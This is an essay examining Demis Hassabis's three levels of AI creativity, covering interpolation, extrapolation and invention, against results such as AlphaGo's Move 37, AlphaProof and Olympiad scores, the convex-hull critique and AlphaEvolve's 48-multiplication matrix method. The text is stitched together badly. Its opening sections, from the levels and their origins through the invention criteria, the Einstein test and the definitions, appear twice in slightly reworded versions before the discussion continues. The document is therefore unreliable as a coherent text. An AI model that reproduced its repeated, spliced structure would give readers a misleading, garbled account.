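# Hassabis's three levels of AI creativity, tested against results from Move 37 to 2026

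## The three levels and what would count as invention

Demis Hassabis sorts machine creativity into three levels: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. He has said repeatedly since 2022 that AI can interpolate and extrapolate but cannot yet invent. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of the company, now Google DeepMind, until 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet.

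Hassabis takes his main examples from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In the July 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, he described interpolation as "an averaging of all the examples you see". He illustrated it with a program that looks at millions of cat pictures and then draws an average-looking cat. In Go, interpolation would produce an opening that blends openings from recorded games.

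Extrapolation goes beyond the known examples while the rules and the goal stay fixed. Hassabis's example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo got much of its strength from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples.

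Invention would be coming up with Go itself. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, Hassabis sets three conditions for a problem to suit today's AI: a huge space of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Finding a good Go move, such as Move 37, meets all three, with winning as the objective, but nobody has a similarly clear objective for inventing a game.

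On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis tried to write instructions for inventing a game. It should take five minutes to learn and more than a lifetime to master, be beautiful, and be playable in three or four hours. He said at the time that nobody could give a program such abstract instructions. That problem is mostly solved, since anyone can now type them into a chatbot and get a set of rules back, but the question remains whether the game is any good.

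### Where the levels come from

Hassabis had described the three levels by 1 July 2022, when the podcast episode came out. That is fifteen months before the panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, recorded on 7 October 2023 (CBMM, 2023), to which *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) traces them. The episode already uses the examples of cats, Move 37 and the invention of Go, though Hassabis then called the top level "out-of-the-box thinking or true innovation". According to CBMM's transcript of the panel, he said he had talked about the levels before, perhaps at the same centre. He had given a talk there in March 2019, which CBMM (2019) announced as being about "self-learning systems".

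Hassabis may have presented the levels still earlier, in a lecture on AI and creativity at the Royal Academy in London on 17 September 2018. Rothschild Foundation (2018) published a recording, and two people in the audience wrote about the lecture. Chadwick (2018) describes Move 37 and an Atari-playing program that learned to tunnel round the side of a wall of bricks. Saumarez Smith (2018), in *Demis Hassabis*, recalls a contrast between chess computers and the unexpected moves of the Go program. Neither mentions the levels, but these are short blog posts, which would be likely to leave out a three-part classification. The scheme therefore dates from July 2022 at the latest and may well have appeared earlier.

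Separating creativity into levels lets Hassabis reconcile two of his earlier statements. In November 2015, four months before Move 37, he told a London audience that machines were "a long way" from true creativity, according to RTS's *Will smart machines out-create us?* A few years later, in Game Changer's *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, an interview for a chess book, he called AlphaGo's moves highly original, creative and beautiful.

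Hassabis's later restatements keep the same structure but use his terms a little less consistently. On 10 March 2026, the tenth anniversary of the match, he wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that "true original invention" would mean inventing "a game as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". In the same passage he called Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, although that had been his name for the level AI has not reached. In June 2026, in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026), he described true creativity as forming a new concept that does not just extrapolate from what humans already know.

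### What he would accept as invention

At the 2023 panel, Hassabis asked for a game that experienced players would regard as a classic. This is a higher standard than a legal set of rules, which a program can generate by the thousand. His parallel examples from art are Picasso arriving at cubism and Mozart starting a genre instead of producing a pastiche of existing ones.

In mathematics, Hassabis's criterion for invention is a new conjecture, a precise statement that people believe to be true but have not yet proved. Fermat's last theorem was one for more than three centuries. At the panel on 7 October 2023, the chair, Tomaso Poggio, asked whether current models or their next successors could state a new, non-trivial conjecture, and stressed that he meant stating, not proving. Hassabis thought they could not, and put a great mathematician's new conjecture alongside cubism and the invention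 of Go. AI systems proved a great many open conjectures in late 2026, but his criterion predates those proofs and was not a response to them.

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Hassabis himself said that AI could maybe prove something people gave it but could not come up with a new conjecture or hypothesis (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). He put it more strongly at Davos in January 2026. Talking to Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, he asked for a "breakthrough conjecture" and said it didn't matter how many Erdős problems (questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős) AI solved. In his conversation with Manyika in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of the journal *Dædalus*, the standard is a conjecture as beautiful or meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are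 spread.

So the distinction between posing and proving predates the proofs by three years, and even the demanding version predates them by most of a year. But a system could produce something "new" that falls far short of a "breakthrough". At the 2023 panel, Poggio raised the standard from stating a conjecture to inventing group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, objected that this was a different and much higher demand. David Siegel, a hedge-fund founder on the same panel, asked how anyone would benchmark creativity at all.

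Proofs are much easier to judge than conjectures. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so mathematicians who use it need not rely on a referee to do so. They have no such tool for deciding whether a conjecture was worth posing. Hassabis's test in *Dædalus* is that mathematicians should agree the conjecture is very meaningful. He also wants several inventions, in physics or games as well as mathematics, before he would consider a system a candidate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including their highest creativity.

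His best-known criterion, the Einstein test, is whether an AI trained only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's theories can find that theory. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he set the cutoff at 1901 and the target as special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. But in *Dædalus*, the cutoff is 1910 and the target is general relativity, published in 1915.

The version with a 1911 cutoff and general relativity comes from Hassabis's visit to India in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) places the remark at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) places it in Bangalore on 17 February, in an interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science. IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) confirms that Mayya moderated a conversation with Hassabis there that day. Hassabis may have said it in both cities.

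The version with a 1901 cutoff is harder than the one with a 1911 cutoff. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and Hermann Minkowski had merged space and time into one geometry. A model with the 1911 cutoff would have both ideas, and could read in Einstein's papers that relativity still had to accommodate gravity. A model with the 1901 cutoff would have Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the puzzling failure of experiments to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but much less guidance on what to do with them.

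The wording also doesn't specify what the examiner may tell the model. A prompt such as "make gravity consistent with special relativity" gives the model much of the question, and Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science.

### Testing the definitions

Interpolation and extrapolation have older, literal meanings in statistics. A new data point is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of the known points, x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with no negative weights and the weights adding up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data, and any point outside it is an extrapolation. Hassabis's talk of "averaging" fits this definition closely.

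Suppose the known examples are three houses, one of 40 square metres with 2 rooms, one of 80 with 4, and one of 120 with 6. A house of 100 square metres with 5 rooms lies inside the hull, halfway between the larger two. A house of 100 square metres with 2 rooms lies outside, even though its area and number of rooms are each within the known range, because every weighted average of the three houses that comes to 100 square metres has exactly 5 rooms. An unfamiliar combination is therefore enough to put a house outside the hull when there are two measurements, whereas with one measurement it had to be bigger or smaller than anything seen.

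Adding measurements makes this worse quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 known examples and one new one, all drawn at random from the same source. On any single measurement, the new example has a 2/1,001 chance of being the largest or smallest of the 1,001, so it stays within the known range about 99.8% of the time. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If those values were independent, the chance of staying in range on all of them would be about 0.998 to the power 3,072, or 0.2%. Real pixels depend on one another, which raises the figure. But an example can be in range on every measurement and still fall outside the hull, as the two-room house showed.

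Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, turned this into a general objection. They start from an older theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d known points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and pictures have far more dimensions than that. In standard image collections, they found that the share of unseen pictures inside the hull also fell to nearly zero as they used more pixels. They concluded that whether new data falls inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model handles it.

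Taken literally, this definition breaks the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. A newly generated average-looking cat is almost certainly outside the hull of the training pictures, so Hassabis's own example of interpolation would count as extrapolation. (The pixel average of a million cat photographs is a brown blur.) Budd and Scarfe quote a textbook's version of a common complaint, that neural networks interpolate well within their training but do not extrapolate well outside it. That can be right only if "outside" means something other than outside the hull.

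Hassabis plainly means something else by extrapolation. Move 37 was a legal move on one of the board's 361 points, so it was not numerically out of range, but it was outside expert practice. His extrapolation is therefore relative to a community. A result qualifies if the people who know the field would not have produced it, and they may well disagree about that. The line between extrapolation and invention depends on whether someone supplied the rules and the goal, not on distance from the data, so the high-dimensional result doesn't affect it.

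The philosopher Margaret Boden had proposed a similar classification decades earlier, without the statistical terms. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches a space whose rules stay fixed, and transformational creativity changes the rules, making previously impossible ideas possible. In *The Types of Creativity*, du Sautoy gives the classification of the finite simple groups as an example of exploration. Mathematicians began with four axioms and spent 150 years listing every basic building block of symmetry. He reports that Boden believed exploration makes up 97 percent of human creativity. If she was right, a machine confined to extrapolation could still do nearly everything people call creative.

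Boden's and Hassabis's schemes line up only roughly. Boden classes a striking analogy as combinational. At the 2023 panel Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reported that GPT-4 could say what a compost heap and an atom bomb have in common (both are chain reactions), and Hassabis classed spotting such analogies as extrapolation. In 2025 Hassabis suggested that analogy might also lie behind the greatest scientists' leaps, which would make it a route to invention too.

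Transformation is harder to fit into the scheme. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that changing the rules is itself exploration, in a space of possible rules. On this view, the inventor of Go was searching the space of board games, and Hassabis's 2022 list of requirements would serve as the objective. The more precisely anyone can state that objective, the more invention becomes extrapolation. I think this is a weakness in the scheme, but it matters less in practice because nobody has written down what makes a question in physics or mathematics worth asking.

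## The three levels and what would count as invention

Demis Hassabis sorts machine creativity into three levels: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. He has said repeatedly since 2022 that AI can do the first two but cannot yet invent. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. He was chief executive of the company, now Google DeepMind, until 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

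Hassabis takes his main examples from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's July 2022 episode, *Demis Hassabis*, he described interpolation as "an averaging of all the examples you see". He gave the example of a program that looks at millions of cat pictures and draws an average-looking cat. In Go, interpolation would be an opening that blends openings from recorded games.

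Extrapolation goes beyond the known examples while the rules and the goal stay fixed. Hassabis's example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo owed much of its strength to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples.

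Invention would be coming up with Go itself. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, Hassabis says a problem suits today's AI when it has a huge space of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Finding a good Go move, such as Move 37, meets all three conditions because the objective is to win, but nobody has an objective of that sort for inventing a game.

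On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis tried to write instructions for a program to invent a game. The game should be beautiful, take five minutes to learn and more than a lifetime to master, and take three or four hours to play. He said then that nobody could give a program such abstract instructions. That has mostly changed. Anyone can now type them into a chatbot and get a set of rules back, though the rules may not make a good game.

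### Where the levels come from

Hassabis's three levels date back to at least 1 July 2022, when the Lex Fridman Podcast released an episode in which he used the examples of the cats, Move 37 and the invention of Go. He then called the top level "out-of-the-box thinking or true innovation". *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) traces the levels to a panel fifteen months later at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, recorded on 7 October 2023 (CBMM, 2023). According to CBMM's transcript, Hassabis said at the panel that he had talked about the levels before, perhaps at the same centre. He had given a talk there in March 2019, announced as "Self-Learning Systems" (CBMM, 2019).

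Hassabis may have presented the levels even earlier, in a lecture on AI and creativity at the Royal Academy in London on 17 September 2018. Rothschild Foundation (2018) published a recording, and two people in the audience wrote short blog posts about the lecture. Chadwick (2018) describes Move 37 and an Atari-playing program that learned to tunnel through the edge of a wall of bricks. Saumarez Smith (2018), in *Demis Hassabis*, recalls a contrast between chess computers and the unexpected moves of the Go program. Neither post mentions the levels, but posts this short could easily have left them out. The scheme therefore dates from July 2022 at the latest, and an earlier appearance would not be surprising.

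Separating creativity into levels lets Hassabis keep two opinions that had seemed to conflict. In November 2015, four months before Move 37, he told a London audience that machines were "a long way" from true creativity, as RTS's *Will smart machines out-create us?* reported. A few years later, in *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, an interview for the chess book Game Changer, he called AlphaGo's moves highly original, creative and beautiful.

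Hassabis's later restatements keep the same structure but use its terms slightly less consistently. On 10 March 2026, ten years after the match, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that "true original invention" would mean inventing "a game as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". In the same passage he called Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, a phrase he had earlier used for the level AI has not reached. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that in June 2026 Hassabis described true creativity as forming a genuinely new concept that does not just extrapolate from what humans already know.

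### What he would accept as invention

At the 2023 panel, Hassabis asked for a game that experienced players would regard as a classic. A legal set of rules is not enough, since any program can generate those by the thousand. His parallel examples from art are Picasso arriving at cubism and Mozart starting a genre instead of producing a pastiche of existing ones.

In mathematics his criterion is a new conjecture, a precise statement that people believe to be true but have not yet proved. Fermat's last theorem was one for more than three centuries. Hassabis set this criterion before AI systems proved a great many open conjectures in late 2026, so he did not raise the bar in response to those proofs. At the panel on 7 October 2023 the chair, Tomaso Poggio, asked whether current models or their next successors could state a new, non-trivial conjecture, and stressed that they would not have to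 prove it. Hassabis thought they could not, and put a great mathematician's new conjecture alongside cubism and the invention of Go.

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Hassabis said that AI could maybe prove something people gave it, but could not come up with a new conjecture or hypothesis (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). He was firmer in January 2026, when he told Kantrowitz at Davos that he wanted a "breakthrough conjecture" and that it didn't matter how many Erdős problems, the questions Paul Erdős left behind, AI solved (*Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*). His conversation with Manyika in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Dædalus* gives the example of a conjecture as beautiful or meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed.

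So the distinction between posing a conjecture and proving one was drawn three years before the proofs, and even its more demanding version came most of a year before them. But a result could be "new" and still fall far short of a "breakthrough". At the 2023 panel, Poggio moved from stating a conjecture to inventing group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, objected that this was a much higher demand. David Siegel, a hedge-fund founder on the same panel, asked how anyone would benchmark creativity at all.

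Proofs are much easier to judge than conjectures. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so they need not rely on a referee to do it. They have no such tool for deciding whether a conjecture was worth posing. Hassabis's test in *Dædalus* is whether mathematicians agree that the conjecture is very meaningful. He also wants to see several inventions before he would consider a system a candidate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including their highest creativity.

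His best-known criterion is the Einstein test, which checks whether an AI trained only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's theories can find that theory. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he set the knowledge cutoff at 1901 and the target as special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In *Dædalus*, the cutoff is 1910 and the target is general relativity, which dates from 1915.

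The version with a 1911 cutoff and general relativity comes from Hassabis's visit to India in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) places the remark at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) places it in Bangalore on 17 February, in an interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science. IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) confirms that Mayya moderated a conversation with Hassabis there that day. He may have said it in both cities.

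The test is harder with a 1901 cutoff than with a 1911 cutoff. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and Hermann Minkowski had merged space and time into one geometry. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with both ideas and could learn from Einstein's papers that relativity still had to accommodate gravity. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the puzzling failure of experiments to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but far less guidance on what to do with them.

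The wording also does not specify what the examiner may tell the model. A prompt such as "make gravity consistent with special relativity" supplies much of the question, and Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science.

### Testing the definitions

The terms interpolation and extrapolation come from mathematics, where they have a literal meaning. A new data point x is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of the known points, x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with no negative weights and the weights adding up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data, and anything outside it is extrapolation. Hassabis's use of "averaging" closely fits this definition of interpolation.

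Suppose the three known houses are 40 square metres with 2 rooms, 80 with 4, and 120 with 6. A house of 100 square metres with 5 rooms lies inside the hull, halfway between the larger two. A house of 100 square metres with 2 rooms lies outside, even though its area and number of rooms are both within the known range, because every average of the three houses that comes to 100 square metres has exactly 5 rooms. With one measurement, a house would have to be bigger or smaller than all the known ones to lie outside, but with two, an unfamiliar combination is enough.

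The chance that a new example falls inside the hull drops quickly as measurements are added. Suppose there are 1,000 known examples and one new one, all picked at random from the same source. On any single measurement, the new example is the largest or smallest of the 1,001 with probability 2/1,001, so it stays within the known range about 99.8% of the time. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If those values were independent, the chance of staying in range on all of them would be about 0.998 to the power 3,072, or 0.2%. Real pixels depend on one another, which raises the figure. But an example can stay in range on every measurement and still fall outside the hull, as the two-room house showed.

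Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, turned this into a general objection. They started from an older theorem about random points in a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of known points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and pictures have far more than 100 dimensions. In standard image collections, the share of unseen pictures inside the hull also fell to nearly zero as the researchers used more pixels. They concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model handles new data.

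Taken literally, this undermines the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. Hassabis's own example of interpolation, a new picture of an average-looking cat, becomes extrapolation because the picture is almost certainly outside the hull of the training pictures. The true average of a million training photographs would be inside the hull, but it would be a blur. Budd and Scarfe quote a textbook's version of a common complaint about neural networks, that they interpolate well within their training data but do not extrapolate well outside it. That can be right only if "outside" means something other than outside the hull.

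Hassabis clearly uses "extrapolation" to mean going beyond what experts in a field do, not beyond a numerical range. Move 37 was a legal move on one of the board's 361 points, but it was outside expert practice. A result therefore qualifies if the people who know the field would not have produced it, and they may well disagree about whether they would have.

The line between extrapolation and invention depends on whether the system came up with the rules and the goal or got them from someone else. Because it doesn't depend on distance from the data, the high-dimensional result doesn't undermine it. The creativity theorist Mark Runco, whom Budd and Scarfe discuss, goes further and calls the output of AI pseudo-creativity, partly because AI systems do not find their own problems.

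The philosopher Margaret Boden had proposed a similar classification decades earlier, without the geometric terms. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches a space whose rules stay fixed, and transformational creativity changes the rules, making previously impossible ideas possible. In *The Types of Creativity*, du Sautoy gives as an example of exploration the classification of the finite simple groups, in which mathematicians began with four axioms and spent 150 years listing the basic building blocks of symmetry. He reports that Boden believed exploration makes up 97 percent of human creativity. If she was right, a machine that could only extrapolate might still do nearly everything that people call creative.

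The two schemes match only roughly. Boden classes a striking analogy as combinational creativity. At the 2023 panel Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reported that GPT-4 could say what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb (both involve a chain reaction), and Hassabis classed spotting such analogies as extrapolation. In 2025 he suggested that the greatest scientists might make their leaps by analogy, which would make it a route to invention too.

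Transformation is harder to distinguish from exploration. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that changing the rules is itself exploration, at a higher level, in a space of possible rules. On this view, the inventor of Go was searching the space of board games, and Hassabis's 2022 list of requirements would serve as the objective. The more precisely anyone can state that objective, the more invention becomes extrapolation. This is a weakness in the scheme, but it matters less in practice than in theory because nobody has managed to specify what makes a question in physics or mathematics worth asking.

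Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, replied in May 2026 that the levels are kinds of creativity, not degrees of genius. Hassabis's own phrasing does rank them, since he calls interpolation the lowest level and places invention above extrapolation. But Krier's reading makes the scheme easier to apply. A child who makes up a playground game is inventing, even if the game is not very good. A proof of a famous conjecture may take more ingenuity than almost any new conjecture and still be extrapolation, because someone else posed the question. The exception is a proof that required the mathematician or machine to create a new theory.

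## Google DeepMind's own systems, from Move 37 to the AI co-scientist

Placing a result on Hassabis's levels requires knowing who set the goal and whether experts in the field would have reached the same result anyway. Google DeepMind has published enough about most of its own systems to judge both.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's developers gave it the rules of Go, the objective of winning and a large collection of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later worked in much the same way.

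AlphaGo's policy network is a neural network that takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team used positions from this self-play to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

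During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which tries out many possible continuations before the program commits to a move. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the continuations the search has tried through that move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. At the end of the search, it plays the move it has tried most often.

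P came from the network trained on human moves, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the human-trained network guided the search better, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. P therefore biased the search toward moves humans would likely play, and away from Move 37. Google wrote after the match that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move.

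The formula explains how AlphaGo could choose it anyway. Suppose the policy network gives a familiar move a probability, P, of 30% and an odd one 1 in 10,000. If their average results, Q, are equal, the search will try the familiar move about 3,000 times before the odd one's bonus, u, catches up. But P affects only the bonus, which shrinks with every try. Once the search has tried the odd move and its continuations keep turning out well, its Q overtakes the familiar move's, and the search keeps returning to it. As *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out, Move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low P.

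Rarity alone proves little, since most moves that experts almost never play are blunders. Move 37 was also good. Hassabis says it decided the game, because the stone turned out to be perfectly placed about a hundred moves later. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game AlphaGo lost, was equally unlikely by Google's figures, so Lee also extrapolated in that match.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, started from random play and knew only the rules, so its moves cannot be explained as a blend of human games. A sceptic could still explain Move 37 that way, because AlphaGo started from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered the standard corner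 sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations unknown to them. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse.

AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, so training moved the guess towards the search result, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. After 40 days of training, a larger version still relied heavily on search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone, and a gap of only 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

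AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Its lead researcher, David Silver, said in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that building up knowledge from scratch was almost "the essence of creativity". He also conceded that humans do not need another 2,000 years to work out how to play when a game's rules change. Halina's *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) makes the same point with Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for occupying all four corners of the board and which AlphaGo could not play successfully.

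Halina nevertheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity in Boden's sense, because it changed how people think about Go. According to a common proverb, the third line from the edge is for territory and the fourth is for influence, but Move 37 was on the fifth. According to another, the second line is the route to defeat, but AlphaGo sometimes played along it repeatedly. AlphaGo broke with these conventions without changing any rules. Boden defines a conceptual space by a community's way of thinking, whereas Hassabis's third level requires a new game, so Move 37 can be transformational in Boden's sense and still count as extrapolation on Hassabis's scale.

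### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how the proof-checking language Lean was turned into something like a board game. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof, and Lean checks that it is valid. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which rewards short proofs. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search uses both to choose which tactics to try.

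Every game of Go begins from the same empty board, but a program that learns mathematics needs many different problems. The team used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were inaccurate, but they were still useful practice because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. The main training took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem, such as simplifications and generalisations.

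At the 2024 Olympiad, experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each, whereas students have two sessions of 4.5 hours for the whole exam. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised system, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved, but failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

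Some problems required finding an answer before proving it. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. So the systems found answers as well as proofs, although people still chose the problems.

A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think worked directly from the official problem descriptions, with no need for translation, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). It solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, which met the gold-medal standard. Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel. Its developers had trained it further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of high-quality solutions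 and some general hints about IMO problems. The IMO's coordinators graded the answers but did not examine the system that produced them.

By July 2026, other companies had reached full marks at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports 42 points for dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42 too. The investor Deedy Das gave the questions to four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said all four scored 42.

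Even a perfect score is evidence of extrapolation at most. The organisers choose each problem knowing that a well-prepared student could solve it. Contestants don't have to decide what is worth proving or invent a new branch of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems stay within a "known fixed library of mathematical concepts", whereas research requires adding to it. They leave mathematical taste as an open question.

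Most of these solutions may not even reach the second level if extrapolation means producing something that experts would not have produced, because experts had already solved the problems. An unexpected method could still qualify. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the two graders in 2024, was impressed by a non-obvious construction in one of the proofs. But the score doesn't measure originality, since an unusual proof and a standard one both earn seven points.

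### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs that score well on a measure supplied by people. The user describes the problem, provides a simple starting program and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate. A language model then alters some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into the pool for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system also keeps some variety in the pool by considering features such as a program's length as well as its score.

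AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method computes each of the 16 entries in the answer as a sum of four products, which takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

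Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly. A 1,024×1,024 matrix divides into a 4×4 grid of blocks, each block divides again, and after five rounds only single numbers are left. Strassen's method needs 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications, while the new one needs 48⁵, or about 255 million, roughly 10% fewer. For an n×n matrix, the number of multiplications grows as n to the power 2.792 instead of 2.807. Theorists already had methods with much lower exponents, but these are impractical at any realistic size.

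A method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, but it relies on ab being equal to ba. Blocks don't generally have this property of numbers, so the method can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in 2022, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's advance was therefore to beat 49 with a method that works for complex numbers and can be applied to blocks.

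Mathematicians soon improved on the result without reducing the number of multiplications. In June 2025, Dumas gave a version that uses only rational numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which avoids the extra work of complex arithmetic when multiplying real matrices. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* followed in March 2026, also with 48 multiplications.

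Hassabis called the matrix result AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". The comparison is fair, and the matrix result is arguably the better example of extrapolation. Specialists had wanted such a method for more than 50 years, and anyone can confirm that it works by multiplying out the formulas, whereas nobody has proved that Move 37 was the best move. In both cases people had already decided what counted as better, which was winning the game for Move 37 and using fewer multiplications for the matrix result.

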